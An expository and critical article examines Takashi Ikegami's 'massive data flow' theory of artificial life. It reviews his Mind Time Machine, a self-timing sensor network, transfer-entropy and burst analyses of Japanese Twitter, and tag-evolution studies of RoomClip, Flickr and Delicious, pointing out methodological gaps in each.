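# Takashi Ikegami on artificial life in massive data flows and the web

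## The idea of massive data flow

Takashi Ikegami, a physicist by training, is a complexity scientist at the University of Tokyo who has worked on artificial life since the early 1990s. Since 2011 he has argued that very large flows of data can organise themselves and take on properties of living things, and that the web is the best example.

Artificial life, or ALife, is the study of life by building systems that behave like living things, in software, machines or chemistry. Researchers usually write a few rules for a few kinds of part, run the program and look for lifelike behaviour. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on, and a five-cell pattern called a glider moves across the grid although none of the rules is about movement. Anyone can trace why such models behave as they do, but Ikegami thinks they have too little to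 cope with. Ikegami (2010), in *Studying a Self-Sustainable System by making a Mind Time Machine*, objected that a glider only appears to move itself, and called for artificial life that could "survive" among the unexpected events of the real world.

### Why large models

The growth of digital data gave Ikegami a second reason to leave small models behind. Ikegami (2011) presented *Do we need a theory in the Era of Massive Data Flow?* at the European Conference on Artificial Life in Paris. That year he also ran a session on the question at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence with Mizuki Oka, a computer scientist who became his main collaborator on the subject. Oka and Ikegami (2012), in *Theory in the Era of Massive Data Flow*, admitted that time had run out before anyone proposed a clear direction for research. They wrote that a simple theory and a narrative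 had been convincing ten years earlier, but now nobody seemed to expect any theory to deal with such complex data. They proposed keeping theory but taking it from ALife, whose researchers had spent twenty years on ideas such as autonomy (activity that a system's own dynamics sustain and shape) and open-ended evolution (evolution that keeps producing new kinds of things).

In *Massive Data Flow*, Ikegami and Oka (2013) proposed scaling up the minimal models of ALife to the size of the web, which they called the man-made thing closest to life. They pointed out that much of the web's data now came from interactions between people and bots, programs that roam the web autonomously, collecting and generating data. In *Web System as a Living System*, Ikegami, Oka and Hashimoto (2015) called the web a "large model" for understanding living systems, in contrast to the small models common in physics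 and biology.

The web is a model here in the same unusual sense that a fruit fly is. It is a real thing that researchers can observe more easily than the thing they care about. Researchers can explain something with a small model because it leaves things out, but a large model leaves out so little that it may be as hard to understand as the brain or ecosystem itself. It is also useful only to the extent that it resembles what it stands for.

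In the same paper Ikegami, Oka and Hashimoto return to a result of the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, the law of requisite variety, and consider its bearing on the control of complex systems. The short version, in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014), is that a controller must have at least as much variety as whatever it controls. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) has the longer version, which relates the variety of the disturbances that strike a system, of a regulator's responses and of the outcomes, each as the logarithm of the number of possibilities:

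V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Imagine a greenhouse that faces eight kinds of weather and has a heater with two settings. If, under either setting, each kind of weather produces a different indoor condition, there will be at least four different indoor conditions overall. In base-two logarithms, the disturbances have a variety of 3, the responses a variety of 1, and the outcomes a variety of at least 2. Only more settings can lower this minimum. This is a theorem, and it holds for any regulator, living or not.

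Homeostasis, a system's ability to keep its state within bounds under disturbance, links massive data flows to life. A creature in an open environment meets endless kinds of disturbance, so a short list of fixed responses cannot keep it steady. Oka, Abe and Ikegami (2014) applied this idea to the Internet in *Dynamic Homeostasis in Packet Switching Networks*, where control remains stable while traffic constantly changes.

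The law of requisite variety gives weaker support for large models than it appears to. It does not account for scale. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) gives the example of a large structure in the rain, which need not respond to each raindrop that hits it. A regulator therefore needs variety only at the scales that matter to what it protects. The law is also about control, so it sets no minimum size for a model whose purpose is to explain.

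### From heated fluid to the web

Ikegami and Oka set out the theory most fully in their 2014 conference paper *Massive Data Flows*, which begins with physics. Self-organisation is the appearance of a pattern from interactions among parts, with no plan from outside. When a shallow layer of fluid is heated from below, it stays still while the flow of heat is weak. Once the flow passes a critical value, the fluid begins to turn over and settles into a lattice of hexagonal cells. Water streaming past a cylinder likewise sheds a regular trail of vortices once the stream is fast enough. In both cases a stronger flow from outside produces the order.

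If the flow keeps rising, the pattern decays and the system may break, as the cylinder does when the pressure of the stream gets too great. But the system may also change its own make-up to cope with the excess, which Ikegami and Oka call second-order self-organisation. Their examples are new species, technological innovations and new web services. In the heated layer only the pattern changes and the fluid stays the same, whereas when a new species evolves, the system itself changes. They therefore attribute such changes partly to the excess flow and only partly to the system's own dynamics. They count brains, cells, markets and ecosystems among the systems of this kind, with the web as perhaps the best case, and they use "data" to mean matter and energy as well as information so that one theory can cover them all.

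They call such a system a massive data flow (MDF), which they define as an open system of many differing parts whose dynamics refer to, modify and sustain the system itself. Its patterns arise where flows from within the system meet flows from outside. They contrast MDFs with "Big Data", writing that Big Data has volume, velocity and variety, while an MDF has "vitality". The difference is partly in method. They had argued the year before that picking the important data out of a flow is a way of understanding it by simplifying it, and they wanted a science that kept the complexity.

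The physics at the start of this argument is sound. Experimenters can measure the heat that passes through a layer of fluid and calculate where the cells will appear. The later step is an analogy. It is hard to say which flow, at what level, brings about a new species, and Ikegami and Oka do not try. They propose no critical value for the second transition and no measure that would show it had happened. Web services are a further difficulty because engineers plan them before anyone uses them. A new service counts as self-organisation only if the engineers are part of the system. That view is defensible, but it means the condition "no plan from outside" rules out very little.

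### The Mind Time Machine

Ikegami built something close to such a system before he had a name for it. In March 2010 he showed the Mind Time Machine at the Yamaguchi Center for Arts and Media in Japan. It was a cubic frame, 5.4 metres on a side, with three large screens and fifteen video cameras mounted on its poles. It ran during the museum's opening hours for 67 days.

The machine edited its camera footage in four ways. It assembled one picture from strips of different moments, laid frames from different moments over each other, ran footage backwards, and nested a picture inside itself. A visitor who tossed balls into the air could see them multiply. Most of the cameras pointed at the screens, so the machine also took in its own output.

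A two-layer neural network selected the images to show. The program shrank images to a ten-by-ten grid of points and stored them in the connections of the first layer, where older images slowly faded. The connections to and within the second layer grew stronger or weaker with the activity of the neurons at either end. Each neuron in the second layer stood for a set of images, and the most active one determined which set went onto the screen. The cameras then picked up that picture, which entered the memory and altered what came next. Some 30,000 connection strengths changed throughout the day. Ikegami used no random numbers. The unpredictability came from the surroundings and from the neurons' equations, which were chaotic, meaning they magnified small differences.

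Three such modules ran side by side. The "unconscious" one had nine fixed cameras. The "conscious" one had two fixed cameras and two that the network could turn. The third had no camera and worked from the other screens and its own stored past images.

Ikegami wanted to show that an artificial system could sustain rich activity in an open environment and stay sensitive to it. He also speculated that such a machine could have its own time and might be a step towards machine consciousness. He treated each update of the memory as a tick of its "subjective time" and found that the ticks sometimes ran fast relative to the clock and sometimes nearly stopped. He called the approach maximalism, in contrast with the minimalism of physicists. He later added, in *Mind Time Machine as a Living Technology*, that the machine's purpose was to survive, not to optimise anything, and that its dynamics "die"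 when they freeze at a fixed point.

By that standard the machine died often, going quiet when rain fell all day, after sunset, and occasionally in fine weather. Ikegami identified light as the main factor. The conscious module stayed active for almost the whole day, while the other two lost their complexity and in some cases regained it about six hours later. He deduced that the conscious module had helped to revive them. It may have, but he reports no run with that module disconnected, and a change in the light might have had the same effect in a machine so dependent on daylight. The machine also did not sustain itself unaided for 67 days, because the team reset its starting state every morning and only its long-term memory carried over. Ikegami calls it artificial life because it takes in information, stores it, has "episodic memory" and alters its own connections. He designed all of these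 features into the machine, so it had them on the first morning, before it had survived anything.

### A sensor network that sets its own pace

Two of the five examples in the 2014 paper are Twitter's baseline activity and the bursts in which a word suddenly becomes common there. The easiest example to analyze is a network of sensors. In *Creating space-time affordances via an autonomous sensor network*, Maruyama, Oka and Ikegami (2013) wanted an artificial system that could stay in a real, changing environment for longer than a robot can.

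The network had eight nodes, each with a light sensor, a humidity sensor and a radio link to the rest. Each node also ran an artificial chemistry, a small simulation of chemical reactions. The sensor readings set off the reactions, and the speed of the reactions determined how often the sensors took readings, whereas an ordinary sensor takes them at fixed intervals or on request. Each measurement therefore affected the timing of later ones, and because the nodes exchanged readings, they also affected each other's timing.

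Such a loop has a resting state, in which the network keeps up a baseline activity, and a resonating state, in which the sampling rates begin to oscillate. Maruyama and colleagues located the transition between the two in an emulator, a software copy of the network, and turned the states into sound for an installation. The group also ran the eight nodes for a week in a half-open space. Ikegami and Oka considered the spontaneous switching between rest and resonance the most interesting thing the network did.

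The switching may not be "spontaneous". In the 2013 account, the resonating state emerges when the light changes. If the change in light causes the switch, the network is responding to its surroundings, even if indirectly, whereas the experiment was meant to produce sensors that do more than respond. Comparing the times of the switches with the week's record of light, or holding the light constant, could help distinguish spontaneous switches from responses to light. Ikegami and Oka describe the week in words and report neither test.

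They also present the network as a case of second-order self-organisation under "huge input flows". But its eight nodes have two sensors each, which makes only sixteen streams of readings. The sampling rate changes, but as they describe it, the chemistry that governs the rate stays as its designers wrote it. The network therefore looks more like the heated fluid, where a new pattern forms in an unchanged medium, than like a new species.

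The last two examples are less closely related. In the first, Ikegami and the chemist Martin Hanczyc poured oleic anhydride into strongly alkaline water, producing oil droplets a few hundred micrometres across. The droplets propel themselves by a reaction at their surface and avoid less alkaline regions. The second is a scheme for computers with many processor cores, in which separate strands of a computation work on shared data without locking each other out and resolve inconsistencies afterwards. When the scheme performed best, the rhythm of operations changed from noisy to bursty.

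### How far the idea stretches

With reasonable caution, Ikegami and Oka call a social network, sixteen sensors and a drop of oil "potential" MDF systems. The meaning of the term also varied with the occasion. In *Takashi Ikegami*, a magazine interview, Miyakoshi explained it as the mass of information that people handle in daily life. By 2016 it covered the whole of society. In *Towards a principle of an Alifying Society*, Ikegami looked back on five years of conference sessions based on the idea that an explosive flow of information brings a system to life. He argued that people would need lifelike go-betweens to live in harmony with AI. His example was Doraemon, the robot cat of a Japanese manga, who keeps a pocketful of gadgets. The gadgets would be of little use without the cat, who knows which one is needed.

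In *Parallax Machines*, the anthropologist Lindegaard (2020), who spent about seven months with Ikegami's laboratory on visits in 2017 and 2018, reports a still wider version of the idea. Ikegami told him that patterns of light on a wall, human speech and human beings all emerge from data flows, and that the real world is composed of them. Lindegaard took this as a literal claim about what reality consists of. When he asked what set an MDF apart from any other complex system, Ikegami answered that it operates in an open and unpredictable environment. He said that "computer-generated monsters will never eat you," since even the most elaborate simulations lack such an environment.

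Lindegaard judged the definition "hazy enough" to fit almost any system. He thought this haziness was useful because it let the group discuss brains, markets and the web together and distinguished their work from conventional biology. His thesis studies how a laboratory forms around a charismatic leader, so it is evidence of how the group talked, not a test of the theory. His observation still bears on the theory, because if light on a wall and a person are both massive data flows, the term cannot separate the living from the non-living. The 2014 version is stricter and excludes light on a wall, which does not rebuild itself to cope with excess. But that version depends entirely on second-order self-organisation, the one notion for which there is no measure.

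Ikegami and Oka (2015) give a better account in a short paper written between the two versions, *MDFの示す生命性について* (roughly, "On the lifelikeness of MDF"). They name three properties and link each to a line of research. The first is homeostasis. The web is robust in some respects and fragile in others, which the group had studied with a simulator of Internet traffic. The second is a very large number of degrees of freedom, the quantities needed to determine what a system does. Ikegami and Oka suggest that a system with enough of them shows properties that, like temperature and unlike mass, do not simply add up with its size, and simulated flocks with vast numbers of birds had behaved in unexpected ways. The third is evolvability, the capacity to keep evolving, which they saw in web services.

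Researchers can test a system for homeostasis, many degrees of freedom and evolvability, and may find that it lacks them. They have no such test for vitality. None of the three properties is enough for life, since a thermostat has a simple homeostasis and a jar of gas has a huge number of degrees of freedom. The claim would be much stronger if a single system had all three, but in 2015 the evidence for homeostasis came from simulated packets, the evidence for many degrees of freedom from simulated birds, and the evidence for evolvability from real web services.

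## Twitter's baseline activity and bursts

The brain stays busy when a person has nothing to do. Some of its regions become less active once the person starts a task, and neuroscientists call these regions the default mode network. Their activity rises and falls slowly, at about 0.1 hertz or less, and is associated with daydreaming and planning for the future. It tends to drop when the regions used for attending to the outside world become active.

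Oka and Ikegami (2013), in *Exploring Default Mode and Information Flow on the Web*, proposed that the web has a counterpart to the brain's default mode. Sometimes the web reacts to events, as when "earthquake" and "nuclear plant" suddenly became common words after the Japanese earthquake of March 2011. Oka and Ikegami call this the reactive mode. But people also tweet "today", "people" and "I" all year round, whatever is in the news, and Oka and Ikegami call this baseline activity the default mode. They suggested that it is sustained by users' timelines, which show the tweets of the accounts each user follows. A user who sees a word there may be slightly more likely to use it, and many such weak influences could maintain a pattern without an outside event, which would give Twitter some autonomy.

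### Transfer entropy

Oka and Ikegami looked for this pattern with a measure called transfer entropy. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, defined it as the amount by which the past of one time series improves the prediction of another, beyond what the other's own past gives. Looking back a single step, the transfer from X to Y is

T(X→Y) = Σ p(yₜ₊₁, yₜ, xₜ) log₂ [ p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ, xₜ) / p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ) ]

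The sum runs over every combination of Y's next value, Y's present value and X's present value. The fraction compares a forecast of Y from both series with a forecast from Y alone. If X adds nothing, the two forecasts are the same, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

Suppose X is a series of fair coin tosses and Y copies X one step late. Y's own past doesn't help predict its next value, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. X's present value removes all of it, so the transfer from X to Y is 1 bit. The transfer from Y to X is 0, because Y contains only past tosses, which don't help predict the next one.

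Some words are far more common than others, and their popularity drifts, so for the comparison with Google, Oka and Ikegami replaced each run of three successive word counts with its rank order. The counts 40, 90, 60 become "lowest, highest, middle", and so do 400, 900, 600. Three values have six possible orders, so each series becomes a sequence drawn from six symbols. This coding also needs less data than binning because it produces fewer patterns. In an example from *Transfer Entropy on Rank Vectors* (2010), runs of four values have 24 rank orders, but sorting each value into one of four bins gives 256 patterns. Estimates still become unstable as the runs get longer.

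### Sources and sinks

Oka and Ikegami took the 1,000 most frequent keywords in Japanese tweets over 302 days from July 2011 and collected the volume of Google searches for the same words. They expected the two services to behave differently because Twitter users repost each other's messages, which keeps topics alive. According to figures they cite, 95% of Google's hot keywords on an average day were new, compared with 72% of Twitter's.

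Google supplied only daily figures, so the comparison with Twitter was daily. The net transfer ran from Twitter to Google for 692 words and from Google to Twitter for 308. The 150 most frequent words leaned towards Twitter slightly more than the 150 least frequent did.

Within Twitter, they calculated the transfer between all pairs of words, using hourly counts in windows of 240 hours. They then added up what each word sent and received, and called words that mainly sent "sources" and words that mainly received "sinks". Frequent words tended to be sources and rare words sinks. The ten words that were most often sources included "I", "now" and "everyone", while the ten that were most often sinks included "game", "map" and Nihonbashi, a district of Tokyo. The top two sources, "lunch" and "lunchtime", were exceptions, as they ranked only 767th and 567th in frequency.

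The direction of information flow also depended on the time step. Oka and Ikegami (2013), in *Information Cascade in Twitter time series*, reported that "today" sent the most information to other words when they counted tweets in steps of about 60 minutes, and received the most at steps of two to four minutes. Rare words tended to show the opposite pattern. Ikegami and Oka interpreted the short steps as local tweeting and the long ones as the "global atmosphere" of Twitter, with different causal relationships at each scale. A simpler possibility is that the short steps hold too little data, since at one-minute steps the series are mostly zeros, and ranking them provides little information.

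Oka and Ikegami concluded from these results that frequent words are active mainly because of Twitter's inherent dynamics. They also concluded that these words form Twitter's default mode, which reduces uncertainty about the rest. Ikegami and colleagues later credited the default mode network with bringing autonomy, evolvability and homeostasis to the web.

### Prediction without influence

Oka and Ikegami acknowledge that transfer entropy measures prediction and cannot establish cause. They cite Lizier and Prokopenko's *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008), which describes it as "observed (conditional) correlation rather than direct effect". Measuring an effect requires changing one variable and observing the other. Information transfer and causal effect can each occur without the other. In a simulated grid of cells that Lizier and Prokopenko studied, the regular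 background had almost no transfer, even though each cell's state depended on its neighbours. Only Twitter could have run the equivalent experiment on its platform, which would be to hide a word from randomly chosen timelines and count what their owners wrote afterwards.

Without such an experiment, the main rival explanation is that something outside Twitter drives many words at once. If X copies a series of coin tosses Z after one step and Y copies it after two, the transfer entropy from X to Y is again a full bit, although X has no effect on Y. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) calls this the common driver effect. Oka and Ikegami wrote that transfer entropy can remove the false contribution of a temporal pattern that two series share, but it does so only as far as Y's own past reveals that pattern. Schreiber pointed out that an analyst can also include a common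 driver in the formula if it is known. Oka and Ikegami's formula does not include the time of day, although it is known.

If the count of "lunch" has risen for three hours, it is probably late morning, and knowing the time helps to predict any word with a daily rhythm. "Lunch" would then be a strong source even if reading it never changed what anyone wrote. This would also explain why such an infrequent word ranked first.

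Daily rhythm could also produce the link with frequency. If an accurate thermometer sits beside one that jitters, the accurate one's readings help predict the jittery one's next reading, because they show the true temperature. The jittery one's readings add almost nothing to a forecast of the accurate one's. Transfer therefore runs from the accurate thermometer to the jittery one, even though neither affects the other. Similarly, a frequent word appears in many tweets per hour, so its hourly count follows the day's rhythm closely, while a rare word's count depends more on chance. Frequent words would then appear as sources and rare words as sinks, even with no influence between them.

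Another problem with the Google comparison is the small amount of data. Each term in the formula combines three symbols with six possible values each, which makes 216 joint patterns. Oka and Ikegami treated 216 as the number of points they needed and had 302, or about 1.4 per pattern. Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, tested the standard estimate on unrelated random series, for which it should be zero. In one set, with 40 points and three possible values, there were about 1.5 points for each of 27 patterns, and the estimate levelled off at roughly a fifth to a quarter of its maximum. Oka and Ikegami found their result fairly robust when they repeated the comparison with counts added up over as many as four days, but four-day totals leave only about 75 points.

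Oka and Ikegami subtract the transfer in one direction from the transfer in the other, which removes some of this bias. Subtraction removes all of the bias only if it is equal in both directions, and it may not be when one series is more regular than the other. *Reducing the Bias of Causality Measures* (2011) describes the usual safeguard, which is to shuffle the driving series many times and subtract the average transfer that remains. Oka and Ikegami do not report doing this. For the network of words, they argue that unrelated words would be sources and sinks equally often at every rank, but the thermometers show that a slope across the ranks can have another cause.

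Still, a split of 692 to 308 is too uneven for a thousand coin tosses, so it probably has a systematic cause. People may tweet about something before they search for it. Google's daily figures may also be noisier than Twitter's.

Calculating transfer entropy pair by pair can miss influence too. In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) describe a series that is 1 whenever two independent coins differed on the previous toss. The coins together determine the series completely, yet the transfer entropy from each coin is zero. A map of Twitter drawn from pairs of words could therefore miss real connections as well as include false ones.

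### What "default" means here

The argument would have a gap even if the estimate were perfect. Oka and Ikegami identify the default mode by how frequent a word is and how rarely it bursts. They infer that outside events have little effect on words with few bursts, so these words must be active by themselves. But sunrise, mealtimes and the working week are also outside events, and they raise and lower word counts while causing few bursts. Oka and Ikegami themselves attribute the rhythm of frequent words to people's "repetitive habits".

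The study attributed the inherent dynamics to timelines but did not examine them. Its data are word counts, with no record of who followed whom or who had read what. The explanation may be right, but the results would look much the same if every user tweeted about their day without reading anyone else's tweets.

The comparison with the brain suggests a better test, which is whether people on Twitter use fewer everyday words when an earthquake strikes. Neuroscientists identified the default mode network because its activity fell during tasks. Oka and Ikegami list the opposition between the default mode and outward attention among the main features of the brain's network, but not among the web's. They could have checked for it, since they had the dates of the earthquakes and the hourly counts of both kinds of word.

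Ikegami and Oka went further in 2014 and classed the default mode as self-organisation of a massive data flow. They saw an aspect of second-order self-organisation in it because the web's connections constantly change and its parts differ. Neither property shows that Twitter changed its make-up to cope with excess input. They did not relate the pattern to the volume of traffic, which they would have had to do to show this.

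### Bursts and their thresholds

Oka, Hashimoto and Ikegami (2014), in *Self-Organization on Social Media*, studied the bursts that interrupt Twitter's baseline activity. They chose the 3,000 most popular keywords from a sample of nearly 300 million Japanese tweets, written by 12.7 million users over two years. For each keyword, they counted how many users wrote it in each ten-minute interval and smoothed the counts.

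An algorithm by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg then divided each series into baseline periods and bursts. A burst begins, roughly, when a word's rate rises above twice its overall average, and a penalty for switching keeps out very short blips. Oka and colleagues measured three things:

- E, the mean count in the baseline period before a burst, and σ, the standard deviation there. The ratio σ/E is the baseline fluctuation.
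- P, the highest count during the burst. The ratio P/E is the height of the burst relative to the baseline.
- S, the sum of all counts during the burst, which is its size.

Oka and colleagues borrowed from statistical physics the expectation that a system that fluctuates more on its own also responds more strongly to a push. This held for "practice", which had taller bursts after larger fluctuations. It held for "school" up to a certain level of fluctuation, above which burst heights varied widely. Large bursts of "school" tended to come around the holidays, when the daily rhythm breaks. Nearly all the bursts of "earthquake", small and large, occurred around a single level of fluctuation. Oka and colleagues call this level the critical threshold and report that each word has its own.

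Oka and colleagues explained the threshold by the origin of the bursts. An endogenous burst grows from talk among users, and an exogenous one follows an outside event. Riley Crane and Didier Sornette, who studied views of YouTube videos, had separated the two by shape. Attention to an outside event jumps at once, so a large share of the burst falls at its peak and P/S is high, whereas word of mouth builds gradually and gives a low P/S. To avoid choosing a cut-off by hand, Oka and colleagues plotted P/S against the scaled size S/E and fitted a line for each word, P/S = a/(S/E), where a is a constant. They labelled the bursts below the line endogenous and the rest exogenous.

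They then tested how well the baseline fluctuation before a burst predicts whether it is labelled endogenous or exogenous. The score averaged 0.85 over the 3,000 words, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that in a random pair of one exogenous and one endogenous burst, the exogenous one has the more variable baseline before it about 85% of the time. They concluded that endogenous bursts occur below the threshold and exogenous ones above it.

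The labels cannot support this conclusion, because the size of the burst cancels out of the rule:

P/S < a/(S/E) is the same condition as P/E < a

A burst therefore counts as endogenous whenever its peak is less than *a* times the baseline. If the baseline is ten users and *a* is 5, every burst that peaks below fifty users is endogenous, whether it built up over a day or in a few minutes. The burst's shape, which Crane and Sornette relied on, does not affect the classification. Oka and colleagues also use P/E as the height they plot against the fluctuation, so their two kinds of burst are the lower and upper parts of that graph. The score of 0.85 shows that taller bursts tend to follow more variable baselines, but not where the bursts came from.

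Part of that relationship may also come from the arithmetic. Both σ/E and P/E divide by the baseline mean, so a quiet period raises both, as may happen with "school" in the holidays.

Oka and colleagues acknowledge that some bursts mix endogenous and exogenous activity, since people repost news of outside events and word of mouth reflects the real world. They also acknowledge that their method would label some of a word's bursts exogenous even if all of them were endogenous, and they caution that their finding "does not imply that any fluctuation actually 'causes' bursts". Their word lists are another reason for caution. The ten words that behaved most exogenously include "earthquake" and "seismic intensity", as expected, but also "morning", "fortune" and "money luck". "Morning" is unexpected because it comes every day, and the 2013 study had counted a regular daily rhythm as the default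 mode.

### Twitter as an excitable medium

Oka and colleagues argue that having a threshold makes Twitter an excitable medium, and Ikegami and colleagues compare it with a brain and with certain chemical systems. In an excitable medium such as nerve tissue, a weak stimulus dies away, but one above the threshold sets off a full response. The medium must then recover before it can respond again. Oka and colleagues suggest that users' shared feeling about a topic can lower its threshold, so that a slight trigger sets off a large reaction.

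This plausibly happens on social media, but the measurements fit the term loosely. A nerve's threshold is a strength of stimulus. Oka and colleagues did not measure any stimulus, and their threshold is based on how much the system was already fluctuating. Nerve impulses are also about the same size whatever sets them off, whereas the bursts above the Twitter threshold range from small to very large. The researchers also report no recovery period. The idea could be tested with earthquakes, because seismologists measure their strength independently of Twitter. If tweet volume jumped at a certain strength and stayed roughly level for stronger earthquakes, the comparison with a nerve would be much better founded.

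Ikegami and Oka take this excitability as a sign of self-organisation and mention that burst sizes follow power laws, in which small bursts are common and very large ones are rare but not negligible. Physicists associate power laws with systems that reach a critical point on their own. Yet of the 3,000 words, only 1,240 had exogenous bursts that fitted a power law well, and only 434 had endogenous bursts that did. Oka and colleagues note that such laws can also arise from the way people queue their tasks, and they left the question for later work.

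### People and bots

The most obvious objection to Twitter's autonomy is that people write the tweets. Oka and Ikegami partly answer this. They expect autonomy to emerge in any medium as it becomes large and complex, and they cite Twitter's "short-term memory" and the kinds of things it responds to as examples. This is reasonable, since neurons are also alive and active on their own, and that doesn't mean a brain has no dynamics of its own. But the medium then has to add something to what its users would do anyway, and neither study compares the same people with and without their timelines.

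Bots wrote some of the tweets. Oka and Ikegami cited an estimate that bots may generate 51% of the traffic on an average website. They proposed removing accounts that post extreme numbers of tweets within seconds, but they thought it impossible to remove every bot. They argued that bots that cannot be told from people are "an essential part of the Web" because they maintain its overall activity and may prompt people to act. In 2014, Oka and colleagues reduced the effect of bots by counting users instead of tweets, so an account that posted a word a hundred times in ten minutes counted once.

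Including the bots is consistent if the system under study is the whole web, but it makes the baseline weaker evidence of self-organisation. An account that posts "good morning" at seven every day adds to the baseline because its owner set a timer, and the bursts of "fortune" and "money luck" may well come from automated horoscopes. Counting users does not help when many such accounts post at the same hour.

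### Later work

No independent group appears to have repeated either Twitter study. Oka and colleagues wrote that the 2014 results supported the default mode, but those results came from the same group and used Twitter data from an overlapping period.

Later researchers approached the underlying problem more directly with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. The rate of posting at time t is

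λ(t) = μ + Σ g(t − tᵢ)

where μ is the rate of posts that nothing on the service prompted, and the sum adds the influence g of every earlier post, made at time tᵢ. Oka and Ikegami, in *Vitality Indexes in the Web Services*, fitted such a model to about three years of posts on RoomClip, a Japanese site for photographs of home interiors. From about July 2013 both the unprompted posting and the effect of posts on each other rose sharply at intervals, although the number of users had not suddenly increased. They attributed the change to a new "atmosphere" among the users. *Identifying exogenous and endogenous activity in social media* (2018) develops a related method that estimates the outside and inside contributions from posting times alone, and tests it on artificial data in which the true answer is known.

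This is a better test than sorting bursts by height because the model has an explicit term for posts that lead to other posts. It can still count a shared routine as influence. If μ is constant over the day, the model will count the noon rush of tweets about lunch as people prompting each other, so μ has to vary with the time of day.

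## Photo tags, large flocks and packet networks

Ikegami's group also found its main evidence that the web evolves on RoomClip, the Japanese site for photographs of home interiors. People who post a photo there tag it with short labels, such as "#cactus", that help others find it, a practice researchers call social tagging. Users can make up any tag they like, and the company's records show when each tag first appeared.

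Oka, Hashimoto and Ikegami made the first version of the argument in 2015, in *Open-ended evolution in a web system*. They used three years of posts from RoomClip, a photo-sharing site that by then had about 410,000 users. They compared a photo to a phenotype, the observable traits of an organism, and its set of tags to a genotype, the genes behind those traits. About 5% of the tags on each new photo had never appeared before, and people put more tags on each photo as the site grew. The paper counts a system as open-ended if it keeps creating new tags, as RoomClip did.

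This definition is too loose, because a very simple random model also meets it. In the Yule–Simon process, a program adds one tag at a time. With a fixed probability it creates a new tag, and otherwise it repeats an old one, chosen in proportion to how often each has appeared. After the sequence A, B, A, A, B, C, B, A, a repeated tag will be A with probability 4/8, B with 3/8 and C with 1/8. The program never stops creating tags, but nothing in it adapts. Oka and colleagues themselves report that the process describes the growth of RoomClip's vocabulary well.

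They also drew a family tree of photos based on the proportion of tags that two photos shared. This compares the photos' genotypes (their tags) but ignores their phenotypes (what they show). Shared tags also don't establish descent, which a family tree is supposed to show, because two people can each tag a photo "cactus" without having seen the other's.

### New combinations of tags

*Open-ended Evolution and a Mechanism of Novelties in Web Services* (Ikegami, Hashimoto and Oka, 2019) changed the analogy, treating a tag as a species and the human user as a hidden environmental resource. The comparison makes some sense, because a tag lasts only while people keep using it. The paper also studied two larger services in addition to RoomClip. Its data covered nearly four years of Delicious, a bookmark-sharing site (140 million uses of 2.5 million different tags), nearly two years of the photo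 site Flickr (110 million uses of 1.6 million tags) and nearly four years of RoomClip (8.8 million uses of 330,000 tags).

New tags kept appearing on all three services, but the share of posts containing a new tag eventually fell to 10% or less. This is awkward for Oka and Ikegami's 2016 proposal that a non-declining rate of new tags is a sign of vitality. RoomClip's rate had looked almost constant in 2016, when they had a shorter record and used a slightly different measure.

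Ikegami and colleagues therefore also measured the rate at which pairs of tags appeared together on a post for the first time. A thousand tags make 499,500 possible pairs, so a service can keep producing new pairs long after new tags have become rare. The researchers compared this rate with that of a version of the Yule–Simon process that adds a set of tags at each step.

The rate of new pairs rose slightly over time in the random model but gradually fell in the real services. Ikegami and colleagues explain the difference by noting that users do not pair tags at random, and that a new tag tends to appear with other recent ones. This is good evidence that tagging has a structure the random model lacks. But if the rate of new pairs is used to measure open-endedness, the random model scores higher than the web.

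### What a service is for

How people create new tags also depends on how they use a service. In *How the nature of web services drives vocabulary creation in social tagging*, Sato, Oka and colleagues (2016) compared four services to see whether posts with more tags had a larger share of brand-new ones.

| Service | Users in the data | Mean tags per post | Share of new tags as a post has more tags |
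|---|---|---|---|
| Delicious | 532,924 | 2.96 | Rises slightly |
| Flickr | 319,686 | 4.01 | No clear change |
| Instagram | 2,110 | 7.82 | Falls |
| RoomClip | 32,852 | 4.53 | Falls |

Sato and colleagues attribute the pattern to two motives. People filing bookmarks for personal use may invent precise labels, because nobody else has to know them. A tag that no one searches for is useless to someone who wants strangers to find a photo, so extra tags on such a post are mostly ones already in use. A separate measure of how often each user reuses tags broadly supported this division, although Flickr's users were very mixed.

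Four services are too few to separate the effects of design from those of their other differences, and the Instagram data came only from people who had joined particular events. Some effects of design are clear, though. Instagram temporarily blocked comments on content with more than 30 tags, which left a gap in the data at that number. RoomClip made users pick one of nine official tags before adding their own, and Sato and colleagues had to remove those nine from the analysis. Ikegami and colleagues also say that a change to the system, such as search engine optimization, could explain why they saw posting speed up as the services matured.

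### Tags that change their meaning

Ikegami and colleagues regard changes in the use of tags as their primary discovery. They define a tag's meaning in a given week by the other tags on the same posts, and compare two weeks, t and s, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ [D(pₜ‖q) + D(pₛ‖q)], where q = ½(pₜ + pₛ)

Here pₜ and pₛ give the share of each accompanying tag in the two weeks, q is their average, and D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q) measures how far p departs from q. The divergence is 0 if the accompanying tags are the same in the same proportions, and 1 if the two weeks have none in common. Suppose "#cactus" appears equally often with "#plant" and "#window" one week, and equally often with "#plant" and "#shelf" the next. In the average, "#plant" has a share of a half and the other two have a quarter each, so the divergence is 0.5.

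Most tags on all three services approached a stable meaning, as "#cactus" did on RoomClip, but "#2004" on Flickr never did. The most interesting case was "#sharetonsha-kai", slang from the island of Kyushu that combines "fashionable" with "club". It spread across western Japan and became linked with many other tags, and its week-to-week divergence kept spiking.

The Flickr example shows a weakness in the method. The tags that accompany "#2004" vary even though its meaning hardly changes, because people attach it to weddings, dogs and holidays from that year. The same may be true of "#sharetonsha-kai", if it identifies a club whose members photograph different things. The divergence is also high for any tag that few people use in a week, since two small samples of posts will differ by chance. Splitting one week's posts at random into two halves would show how much of the divergence is due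 to chance, but Ikegami and colleagues report no such check.

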